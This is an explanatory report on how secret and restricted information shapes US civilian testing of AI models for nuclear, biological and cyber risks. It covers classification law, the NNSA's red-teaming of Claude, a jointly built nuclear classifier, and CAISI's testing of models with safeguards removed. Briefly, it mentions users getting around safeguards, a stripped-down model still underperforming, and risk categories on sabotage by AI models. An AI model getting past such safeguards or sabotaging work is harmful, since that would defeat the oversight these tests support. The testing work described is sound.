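# Classified and Restricted Information in Civilian Oversight of AI Safety

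## What kinds of secret and restricted information does AI oversight involve?

Civilian oversight of AI safety is the testing, review or regulation of artificial intelligence systems by government offices outside the military and the intelligence services. Much of that work needs no secret information, but some does. To judge whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an examiner has to know which of its answers are right, and governments keep many of the right answers secret. To judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an examiner may need to know about software weaknesses that a government has found and kept to itself. A civilian office that wants to test for these dangers therefore has to obtain secret information, protect it, and still report what it found.

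Most of this oversight takes place in the United States, where President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating classified benchmarks for advanced AI models (Mullick, 2026, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*). In the US, "classified" covers several kinds of information, governed by different laws and overseen by different officials. Much of what an AI tester handles is restricted but not classified.

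### The agencies, and what makes one civilian

The Department of Energy funds research and deals with power supply, but it also builds and maintains US nuclear weapons through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The Atomic Energy Act gives the department authority over nuclear secrets across the government, as the Department of Energy (2018) explained when it last rewrote its classification rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is a unit of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. A June 2026 policy makes the NSA's director the "national manager" for those systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

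CAISI is plainly civilian, unlike the NSA. The Energy Department is also civilian, even though its staff make nuclear weapons, because they answer to a cabinet secretary outside the Defense Department. The Army ran the atomic bomb project during the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then moved all of atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian commission, according to a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Energy Department later inherited the commission's weapons work. "Civilian" describes who is in charge, so a civilian office can hold a government's most sensitive secrets, as the Energy Department has for decades.

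### National security information

Most US government secrets are national security information, and their main legal basis is a presidential order, which a later president could replace by signing a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have more regularly set the policy. In mid-2026, federal rules still cited Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Its text is the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009).

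Under the order, information becomes classified only when an official with "original classification authority" decides that it should be. The president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates have this authority, as do officials to whom they have delegated it in writing. The official must find that the US government owns, produces or controls the information, and that it falls within one of eight subject areas, which include intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The official must also reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

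The classification level depends on the damage expected from disclosure: "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The order does not quantify these terms, but an official who is unsure between two levels must choose the lower.

The official who classifies information must also set a date or event that ends the classification. If the official cannot settle on one within 10 years, the classification normally lasts 10 years, and at most 25. Information that would reveal a human intelligence source, or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay secret for longer. Only the official who classified the information, that person's successor or supervisor, or someone with written declassification authority can declassify it early. Information remains classified even if it is leaked.

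Most AI testers will never make an original classification decision, but they will write documents that draw on classified material. Copying, extracting or summarizing such material in a new document is called derivative classification. The writer must carry over the old markings, list the sources, and adopt the longest period of secrecy among them. This requires training every two years but no original classification authority. If a CAISI scientist summarizes a Secret intelligence report, for example, the summary is also Secret to the extent that it reveals what made the report Secret. Agencies also issue classification guides, which are detailed instructions on which facts about a program are classified and at what level.

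Two further provisions matter for testing. A collection of unclassified items can itself be classified if together they reveal a connection that meets the order's standards and that no single item reveals. A list of every question on which a model gave useful weapons advice might qualify. If a government employee or contractor produces new information that seems to need classifying but lacks the authority to classify it, they must protect it and send it to an agency that has the authority. That agency then has 30 days to decide.

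### Restricted Data

With nuclear weapons the starting point is reversed, because information is secret without anyone deciding to classify it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines Restricted Data as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has declassified or moved to another category. People often call Restricted Data "born secret" because Congress made it secret by statute, based on its subject matter. By contrast, the same statute's definition of "defense information", in the U.S. Code, covers only what an agency with the power to classify has "determined" to be such.

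The phrase slightly overstates how the system works now. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is *presumed* to be Restricted Data until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification makes an initial determination. The director must consider, among other things, how widely known the information already is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group get a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains, the director cannot classify the information. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, even for retired weapons, while basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most information about civilian power reactors are presumed open.

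Officials do make decisions about Restricted Data, but it is secret by default. A new fact about how a nuclear weapon works stays secret until the Energy Department concludes otherwise. By contrast, a new fact about, for example, a weakness in a computer network becomes national security information only when an official classifies it.

The presidential order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, but the Energy Department can also classify nuclear information that private people generate without a government contract. This power may matter to companies whose models write about physics. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can make such a determination, which must be in writing, and the department must then publish a notice that it exists.

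Restricted Data uses the same three levels as national security information, with "undue risk to the common defense and security" as the threshold for Confidential, but it has no expiry date. An authorized official must declassify it, and the legal test, in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, is whether the government can publish the data "without undue risk to the common defense and security". This test is looser than the one in the 1946 Act, which allowed publication only "without adversely affecting" the common defense and security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information*.

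Derivative classification also applies to Restricted Data, with tighter rules. Anyone who marks documents as containing Restricted Data must be a trained "RD Derivative Classifier" with expertise in the subject. Those who are not Defense Department staff must also hold a written designation. The Department of Energy added the word "derivative" to the title in 2018 to make clear that these classifiers only apply existing decisions. They cannot decide whether information is Restricted Data if no guide or marked source covers it.

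### Formerly Restricted Data

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It is information that the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly removed from the Restricted Data category because it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as their locations and numbers. The departments must also agree that it can be adequately protected by the armed forces in much the same way as national security information, which makes it easier for the armed forces to work with.

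Some of the nuclear rules still apply after the move. The information has no automatic declassification date, and the two departments share the authority to release it. The government may share it with another country only under a formal agreement for nuclear cooperation, so a US agency could not simply include it in a test shared with a British partner. A similar arrangement between the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence covers secrets about other countries' nuclear programs, which are called transclassified foreign nuclear information.

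### Controlled unclassified information

Much unclassified government information is still restricted. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), information counts as controlled unclassified information if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect it. An agency cannot apply the label just because it would prefer to keep something private. Before this system existed, agencies invented their own markings, which were inconsistent and made sharing needlessly difficult.

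An official or contractor with permission to handle the information designates it as controlled unclassified information by matching it to a category in a public registry that the National Archives oversees. Recipients need a lawful government purpose for having it. This is a much less demanding requirement than a clearance, which is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information. The agency that designated the information can lift the controls, but this does not by itself authorize publication.

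The Energy Department has its own category, unclassified controlled nuclear information, which is based on the Atomic Energy Act. It covers the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them and their materials, and weapons information that was once Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), the secretary of energy or a delegate decides what qualifies. Information qualifies if its unauthorized circulation could reasonably be expected to harm public safety or national defense significantly, by making illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely. Reviewing officials, who must pass an examination and requalify at least every three years, then apply those decisions to particular documents. The inclusion of former Restricted Data complicates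 AI testing, because an agency might write a set of nuclear questions entirely from declassified facts, assume it could publish the set, and then find that the department still controls some of those facts.

### Company trade secrets

A company can create a trade secret without any official's involvement. Information qualifies if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An AI developer's trade secrets could include a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), its training methods, or how its safety filters work. Federal and state trade-secret laws protect the owner against theft, and the owner can publish the information whenever it likes.

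The rules on controlled unclassified information do not cover the company's information while it stays in the company's own systems, provided the company did not create it for the government. If the company gives a copy to an agency, that copy will normally be controlled unclassified information, because the government now possesses it and other laws permit or require officials to withhold it. One example is the exemption for trade secrets in the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone can request federal agency records. The company keeps its rights in the original.

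### An illustration: one test file

Suppose that CAISI and the NNSA test a company's new model for nuclear risk and put everything in a single file. This case is invented, including its levels and numbers.

| Part of the file | What governs it | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's notes on its model and safety filters | Trade-secret law; in the agency's hands, also the rules on controlled unclassified information | The company; the agency only as the law allows |
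| Test questions and correct answers about weapon design, at the Secret level | Atomic Energy Act, as Restricted Data | The Energy Department |
| An intelligence estimate of what a hostile group already knows, at the Top Secret level | Executive Order 13526, as national security information | The agency that classified it |
| The score: 31 correct answers out of 50 | Unsettled until someone finds or writes guidance | Depends on the answer |

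Even the score may be classified, because two unclassified facts can make a classified statement when combined, and "31 out of 50" appears beside the name of a model and the subject of the questions. An RD Derivative Classifier would look for a guide that covers such results. If there is none, the question goes to the director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to say whether existing guidance applies. If it doesn't, the director has 90 days from receiving the material to report a new determination. In the meantime, the score must be protected as at least Secret Restricted Data, even if nobody at CAISI believes it is dangerous.

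The file as a whole must be handled more strictly than any of its parts, because anyone who holds it can read all of it. Its front page must show the highest classification level inside, which is Top Secret because of the intelligence estimate, and must also carry the Restricted Data warning because of the questions. The file is therefore both Top Secret and Restricted Data, although no single part is both. The estimate may have a declassification date, but the file will not be declassified on that date, because Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, even in mixed documents. The company's engineers could not open the file without the right clearances, even to check the notes they wrote themselves.

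The obvious remedy is to keep the parts separate. The rules on controlled unclassified information advise agencies to avoid mixing it with Restricted Data where possible, and the nuclear rules recommend a classified addendum when an agency wants to publish as much as possible. CAISI could put the questions and the estimate in addenda and write a short main report without them. It still could not decide on its own to publish that report if the text might contain Restricted Data. A derivative classifier can remove marked nuclear passages from some documents for use inside the government, but the Energy Department must review anything meant for the public.

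## Why test AI models against classified information, and how is it done?

A test file that mixes nuclear secrets, intelligence and a company's notes is slow to assemble and hard to share, so an agency needs a good reason to create one.

AI models are tested against classified information mainly because testers need to know the right answers, and many of those are secret. If a model gives a detailed reply to a question about how a nuclear weapon works, and the reply is correct, the company that made the model has a serious problem. A wrong reply might even waste a would-be bomb maker's time. A physicist without a clearance can check only the parts that appear in textbooks, and so could raise an alarm over a wrong answer or miss a correct one that resembles the wrong ones around it. The physicist can't rely on the model's tone either. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that biology experts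 who probed its model Claude Opus 4.6 found that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. The finding appears in the model's system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes at release.

A correct answer is dangerous only if it gives someone something they lacked. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves what a person can do, compared with other available tools. They can measure uplift for amateurs by recruiting a group and giving half of them the model, but they cannot recruit a foreign weapons program. Yet one of the thresholds Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6 was whether it could substantially help "moderately-resourced state programs" make weapons. To apply that threshold to nuclear weapons, a tester would need to know where such programs are stuck, and most people with that knowledge work for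 intelligence agencies.

Tests that begin without secret information may also produce information that needs protection. CAISI spent a week testing Opus 4.6's hacking ability and found previously unknown weaknesses in both open and proprietary software, which it committed to reporting to the maintainers. Any attacker could use a list of unrepaired weaknesses, so an office should not run such a test unless it can store the results securely.

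The US government accepted much of this reasoning in October 2024, when President Biden issued a national security memorandum asking the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The memorandum directed the NNSA to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. It called for both unclassified and classified tests, with the classified tests drawing on Restricted Data and secret information about threats.

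### What open testing can settle

The need for secret information depends on the danger being tested. In cybersecurity, testers rarely need a secret answer key because they can try the attack and see whether it works on a test machine. CAISI gave Opus 4.6 hundreds of hacking challenges to solve by itself. Anthropic ran the same model on 37 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public collection, and reported an average success rate of 93% on a single attempt. Secrets matter more for judging whether a model could match a hostile intelligence service, and Executive Order 14409 leaves a cyber threshold to be set through a classified process.

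Researchers can also answer some important questions about biology without classified information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial tested whether beginners can turn a model's advice into successful laboratory work, and observing them answered that question at least as well as any classified document could have.

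The result does not apply to experts or to newer models. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its latest model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. But other researchers can repeat an open trial on a newer model and argue in public about whether the trial was fair.

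The most ambitious open study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people with little or no relevant training to write attack plans. Some had only an ordinary search engine, others had an AI model from the start, and a third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model's help on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. They rated some of the model-assisted plans as equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

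The nuclear exercise was narrower than the others, so its result does not clear the model on nuclear weapons. In the chemical and biological scenarios, participants had to plan how to produce the agent and turn it into a weapon. In the nuclear scenario, which the researchers modeled on real cases, participants had to plan how to acquire what they needed, transport it and take it across a border, but not how to make a weapon. Gupta and colleagues therefore have evidence about smuggling, but little about whether a model could help with the part of the problem that Restricted Data covers.

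Open researchers also face legal limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, lists legal restrictions on research and the classification of evidence among the obstacles to judging how much AI increases weapons risks.

### Proxy tests

An office without access to secrets can also use a proxy test, an unclassified test on a harmless task meant to stand in for a dangerous one. For example, the biosecurity organization SecureBio wrote "creative biology" questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Someone who can answer them might have some of the skills needed to invent a biological weapon, but nobody could learn how to make one from the questions.

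Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of these questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% three months later. Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.5 system card why such scores are hard to interpret. A model that scores poorly probably can't help with inventive weapons work, but a high score doesn't establish that a model can, and nobody knows what score should cause concern. Anthropic used the questions only as a weak sign of whether its models were improving.

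Proxy tests are therefore best at clearing weak models, which is becoming less useful as models improve. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that its automated tests for advanced biological weapons work, including the creative biology questions, were largely "saturated", meaning that models scored too high for the tests to rule out a dangerous ability. The company relied instead on expert judgment and trials with human participants.

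A proxy can also measure the wrong thing. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic announced plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because it increasingly doubted that a good score meant the designs would work in a living cell. The automatic grader could reject valid approaches and pass designs that would do nothing. Nobody could be sure how often this happened without making the designs, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

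More realistic proxies exist, but they are expensive and involve few people. For the same model, Anthropic and the firm Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with experts in using AI. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic concluded that generalists with AI could largely make up for their lack of expertise in this scenario. However, there were only five teams and all of them had the model, so the exercise shows little about how much the model helped. Applying the finding to designing a weapon, rather than defending crops,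 would be a further guess.

To replace that kind of guess with evidence, someone has to compare the proxy with the real task. For nuclear weapons, that would mean giving several models both a harmless set of physics questions and a secret set about weapons, then checking whether the models that score higher on one also score higher on the other. Only people with clearances could do this. If the scores matched in this way, an office without clearances could use the harmless set until newer models made another comparison necessary. A civilian office might therefore need access to secrets only occasionally, and through somebody else, rather than for every test.

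### Where the case for access is strongest

The case for testing against classified information is strongest for nuclear weapons. Testers cannot try out a weapon design as they could a hacking tool, the government has kept the correct answers secret for decades, and the best open study left out weapon production. The case is weakest for ordinary hacking. Biology falls in between because scientists have published much of the relevant knowledge but intelligence about particular attackers would still help.

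Even for nuclear weapons, testers need more than the classified answers to judge how dangerous a model is. Developers train models largely on public text, so a model that gives a correct secret answer may be repeating something that leaked long ago. Testers also have to find out whether a determined person could have found the same answer with a search engine. If so, the model may have saved that person time without giving them anything new. Without this comparison, a classified test will tend to exaggerate the danger.

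Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. A critic of the Amazon study can read its definitions and object to the nuclear scenario, as above. Nobody outside the government can do this with a secret test, even if the questions are badly chosen or the grading is careless. A spy could also steal any copy of the secret questions. These are reasons to limit classified testing to the questions that need it. Nuclear design still needs it, because the alternative is to rely on testers who cannot recognize a right answer.

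Experts who already hold nuclear secrets can run the test and pass on a conclusion, so not every civilian AI office has to hold those secrets itself. The NNSA works with Anthropic in roughly this way.

### The NNSA's tests of Claude

Axios reported in November 2024 that the NNSA had been "red teaming" Anthropic's models since April, meaning that experts were trying to make them misbehave to learn whether people could use them for harmful purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. The experts began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and a pilot program running until February 2025 let them test its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's later system cards, the formal partnership began in February 2024, two months before the testing that Axios described.

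The tests took place in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading commercial model in one. If an NNSA expert typed a classified question into the public version of Claude, that would disclose secret information by sending it to a company's computers. The model therefore has to run inside a secure system, where cleared experts can ask what they like and judge the replies against what they know. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, to prepare Claude for government use.

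Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, citing the sensitivity of the work. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests.

### The nuclear classifier

After a year of testing, the two sides started work on a safeguard. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. A classifier sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does with email. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

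Each side had information that it could not give the other. The NNSA had to protect its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got around this in several steps:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of warning signs, and kept the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
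3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and the two sides repeated the process.

The result was an unclassified tool shaped by people who knew the secrets. The table shows who could see what.

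| Information | NNSA | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear information that the NNSA kept classified | Yes | No | No |
| Detailed results of the NNSA's red teaming | Yes | No, only high-level metrics and guidance | No |
| The list of warning signs | Yes, as its author | Yes | No |
| Artificial test prompts | Yes, to check the labels | Yes, as their author | No |
| Real users' conversations | No | Yes | No |
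| The classifier's overall test scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic reported that in the test the classifier caught 94.8% of harmful prompts, wrongly flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It passed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) originally described this 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but Axios later corrected the story. The distinction matters because a missed harmful prompt might help someone build a bomb, whereas a false flag annoys a legitimate user such as a student.

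The test set was small. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that it had more than 300 prompts, none of them from real users. Anthropic did not give the split between harmful and harmless prompts, but it can be estimated from the three published figures. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so if every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that means roughly 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

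The classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless test prompts, but by the usual statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Harmful conversations are also much rarer in real traffic than in the test set. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear topics and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier with the published detection rate would catch about 95. If it also flagged just 1% of the harmless conversations, it would raise almost 1,000 false alarms, or about ten for every real case. A low false-alarm rate therefore matters a great deal when the danger is rare, and 80 harmless prompts are too few to establish one.

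The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these errors with a second step that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show they were harmless. So the classifier works better as a first filter than on its own. Anthropic also reported that it flagged worrying prompts from the company's own red teamers, who had not known it was running. The company said the classifier performed well on real traffic overall, but did not publish detection or false-alarm rates for that traffic.

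The detection rate also has limits. Anthropic acknowledged that the artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless conversations, while real ones were "more complex and surprising". Someone who really wants weapons information has good reason to disguise their requests. Because the two sides used rounds of test results to improve the classifier, the final score may also overstate how well it works, unless Anthropic kept some prompts aside for the last test.

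The classifier detects whether a user seems to be asking about weapons. Even a perfect classifier would not show whether the model knows anything dangerous, which the red teaming tested. The NNSA has evidence about what the model knows, but has not released it to the public.

### What the NNSA tells Anthropic

Anthropic does not see much of that evidence either. In the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own, does not publish the results of the NNSA's tests, and receives "only high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency. The Opus 4.6 card has a single paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk, compared with more than ten pages of methods and scores on biology.

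The arrangement protects the secrets well, because the company can't leak what it never received, but it makes problems with the model harder to fix. Anthropic's engineers can read a model's answers to a biology test and look for the cause of a bad result, but if the NNSA reports a worrying nuclear score, they may be unable to tell which answers were responsible. They then have to rely on broad measures such as the classifier, which detects a whole type of conversation. Whether the NNSA could safely share more depends on the rules for telling uncleared staff about classified results.

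Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much the nuclear results affect Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four categories of catastrophic risk. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern automated research and sabotage by AI models. None is specifically about nuclear weapons. The contents page of the September 2026 system card likewise lists chemical and biological weapons tests but no nuclear ones. The NNSA may well still be testing Anthropic's models, since the company could leave nuclear risk out of its published categories because someone else handles it. But these categories do not show whether a bad nuclear result has ever delayed or changed a release.

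### CAISI's agreements with developers

The NNSA's partnership covers one kind of danger. CAISI has a broader job as the US government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing commercial models. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

In May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set out the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test models before and after public release and carry out related research. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST says they support "voluntary product improvements", so a company that receives a worrying result is expected to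 act on it voluntarily.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers can learn very little from a refusal about what the model knows. Testers need to find this out because a user may later get around the safeguards, or a thief may steal the model and remove them. They also need the protected version, to see how well the safeguards hold up.

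Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this access. Anthropic gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them early versions of its safeguards, documents explaining how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses, and direct access to its classifiers' scores. At important moments the teams were in touch every day. Anthropic found that deeper access helped the government testers discover more complicated weaknesses, which it then worked to fix. This is the company's own account of a relationship it values, but the finding is plausible because a tester who can see a classifier's score change after each attempt will learn faster than one who sees only a refusal.

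Removing a model's safeguards does not always reveal everything it can do. When Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed, the model still refused, or did worse than it should have, on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. The company did not think this changed its conclusions. A government tester working alone might not notice the problem and might conclude that the model lacks an ability it has.

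Time is another constraint. CAISI had one week for its hacking tests of Opus 4.6 and one week for its biology tests, while the NNSA had been red teaming Claude for a year before work on the classifier began. Other government agencies joined CAISI in both sets of tests. In biology, they examined whether the model could give accurate laboratory instructions and useful ideas to experts "in a national security context". Anthropic's system card describes the exercise but gives no result. CAISI and the British institute were also due to receive a copy of Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities with minimal redactions.

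### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's staff specialize in measuring AI systems and need help from other agencies on weapons and intelligence. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) is meant to provide that help. Its formation was announced on November 20, 2024 (Department of Energy, 2024). Its founding members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, more than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026.

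Under this system, CAISI can arrange access to a model once and bring in experts from other agencies, who may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This saves a company from negotiating separately with every agency that holds relevant secrets. Agencies can also contribute without handing all their secrets to CAISI. But joining the taskforce does not give anyone a clearance or a right to see another agency's information, so an Energy Department expert and a CAISI scientist working on the same model might be unable to discuss its most important answers.

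NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that companies had not released. It did not say how many evaluations used classified information, how many dealt with nuclear weapons, or how often a company changed a model as a result. CAISI has since halted its public reports.

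## How does the Department of Energy decide who may see Restricted Data?

The Department of Energy controls access to Restricted Data, so a CAISI scientist on the TRAINS Taskforce who wanted to see nuclear weapons data would have to go through the department. The department would first have to clear the scientist, and someone would then have to confirm that the scientist's work requires the particular data. Even then, the scientist could use the data only on premises and computers the department has approved. Companies must also undergo a check on their foreign owners.

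### Clearances

The Department of Energy's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* (2017) calls a clearance an "access authorization". Before the department grants one, federal investigators check the person's background. An L clearance requires a "Tier III" investigation, which replaced a check of national and local agency records and credit history. A Q clearance requires a more thorough investigation.

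The table shows what each clearance allows a holder with a need-to-know to see.

| Information | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Restricted Data | Yes | Yes |
| Secret Restricted Data | No | Yes |
| Top Secret Restricted Data | No | Yes |
| Secret Formerly Restricted Data | Yes | Yes |
| Secret national security information | Yes, except intelligence and information about codes and secure communications | Yes |
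| Top Secret national security information | No | Yes |

Someone with an L clearance can read a Secret diplomatic cable but not a Secret nuclear weapon design. If an AI test used Secret questions about nuclear weapon design, everyone who wrote, asked or graded them would need a Q clearance.

At the nuclear weapons laboratories and production plants, some people need an investigation even though they never open a classified document. According to FedLexGraph's *Safeguards and Security Matters*, an unofficial copy of a chapter of the U.S. Code, the energy secretary must ensure an investigation of every employee and contractor at these sites who works in or around a place where Restricted Data is present. A technician who only replaced failed hard drives next to a classified test would need one.

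The chapter sets no deadline for these investigations. It expresses Congress's view that the department should finish background reviews of certain foreign visitors within 15 days, but those reviews draw only on information from the FBI and the director of national intelligence and don't lead to a clearance.

### Need-to-know

A cleared person may see only the information that their job requires. For example, an engineer with a Q clearance who works on weapon safety is not entitled to data on uranium enrichment.

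Need-to-know suits a weapons program, where each job has a defined subject, better than it suits AI testing. A general-purpose model may answer a question about metalworking with a remark about weapon design, so the tester can't know beforehand which secrets a reply will touch. An office could give each subject to a different grader, but it would need more cleared people. Or it could request broad access for a few graders, which need-to-know is meant to discourage.

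*Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires agencies to restrict the Energy Department's classification guides to people who need them, even if the guides are unclassified. An AI company therefore can't simply ask for these guides, which list secret topics, to train its model to avoid those topics.

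### Premises and computers

A private firm that holds Restricted Data under a permit must ask for approval of any location where it will use, process, store, copy, send or handle the data. The request must describe the classified work and the highest level of data involved, and include a security plan and a floor plan, according to CustomsMobile's *Request for security facility approval*, a republished copy of the regulation. The firm must also submit written procedures for protecting the data and teaching its staff the rules. It can't have access to any Restricted Data until the Department of Energy approves those procedures.

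The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified "matter" to include electronic data, whether stored or in transit. A classified test therefore needs an approved area for the conversation logs as well as for the computer that runs the model.

Under the statute that FedLexGraph reproduces, the NNSA's contractors and subcontractors must report a successful intrusion into a covered network within 60 days of discovering it. They must describe the method and supply a sample of the malicious software if they have isolated one. NNSA staff can ask for access to the equipment to find out what the intruder took, under procedures that must reasonably protect trade secrets. The agency can extend these duties to networks that hold only sensitive unclassified information, so a company that hosted only the unclassified part of an AI test might still have to comply.

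An organization can avoid some of this by not storing classified information on its own premises. In February 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, released *Non-Possessing Facility Security Clearance for Laser Isotope Separation Technologies, Inc.* Under a "non-possessing" clearance, a firm's cleared staff can see classified information elsewhere but can't store it at the firm. A small AI office might do best with a similar arrangement, using the NNSA's secure rooms.

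### Foreign ownership

Before the department gives a company classified work, it considers whether foreign owners could direct the company or gain access to its secrets. Officials call this "foreign ownership, control or influence". A company with a foreign shareholder can sometimes still qualify, because the owners may be able to accept an arrangement that keeps them away from the classified work.

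The eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* sets stricter rules for firms that want a permit. An applicant must disclose whether a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates it. Firms controlled by certain countries on an export-control list, or by private citizens of those countries, cannot apply. A firm that wants to build or run a uranium enrichment plant must be free of foreign ownership, control or influence before it can see the relevant data.

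AI developers often raise money abroad and rent computers from other companies. An agency that hires a developer to help with a classified test may therefore have to examine who owns the developer, the cloud provider and any subcontractor that maintains the machines.

### Duties of other agencies

An agency outside the Energy Department can hold Restricted Data but must follow the department's rules. The eCFR requires the head of each such agency to appoint at least one federal official to manage its Restricted Data and send the department that person's contact details within 30 days. The agency must submit its internal rules to the department for review before issuing them. It must also write the requirements into any contract that involves the data.

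The managing official makes sure that staff receive training and that someone periodically checks a sample of the agency's classification decisions. The Energy Department can also review the program on site, after consulting the official about the timing. Most of this work is the same whether five people in the agency see Restricted Data or 500, which makes access a heavy burden for a small office.

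Before staff see any Restricted Data, they must complete training on what kinds of information might qualify, who has to review a document and how to challenge a classification. Only RD Derivative Classifiers may mark documents as containing Restricted Data, and they must repeat their own training every two years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a classifier at one agency can do the same job for another if that agency accepts the classifier's authority and the subject is within the classifier's expertise. A new AI office could therefore borrow a classifier from the NNSA while it trained its own.

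### Access permits

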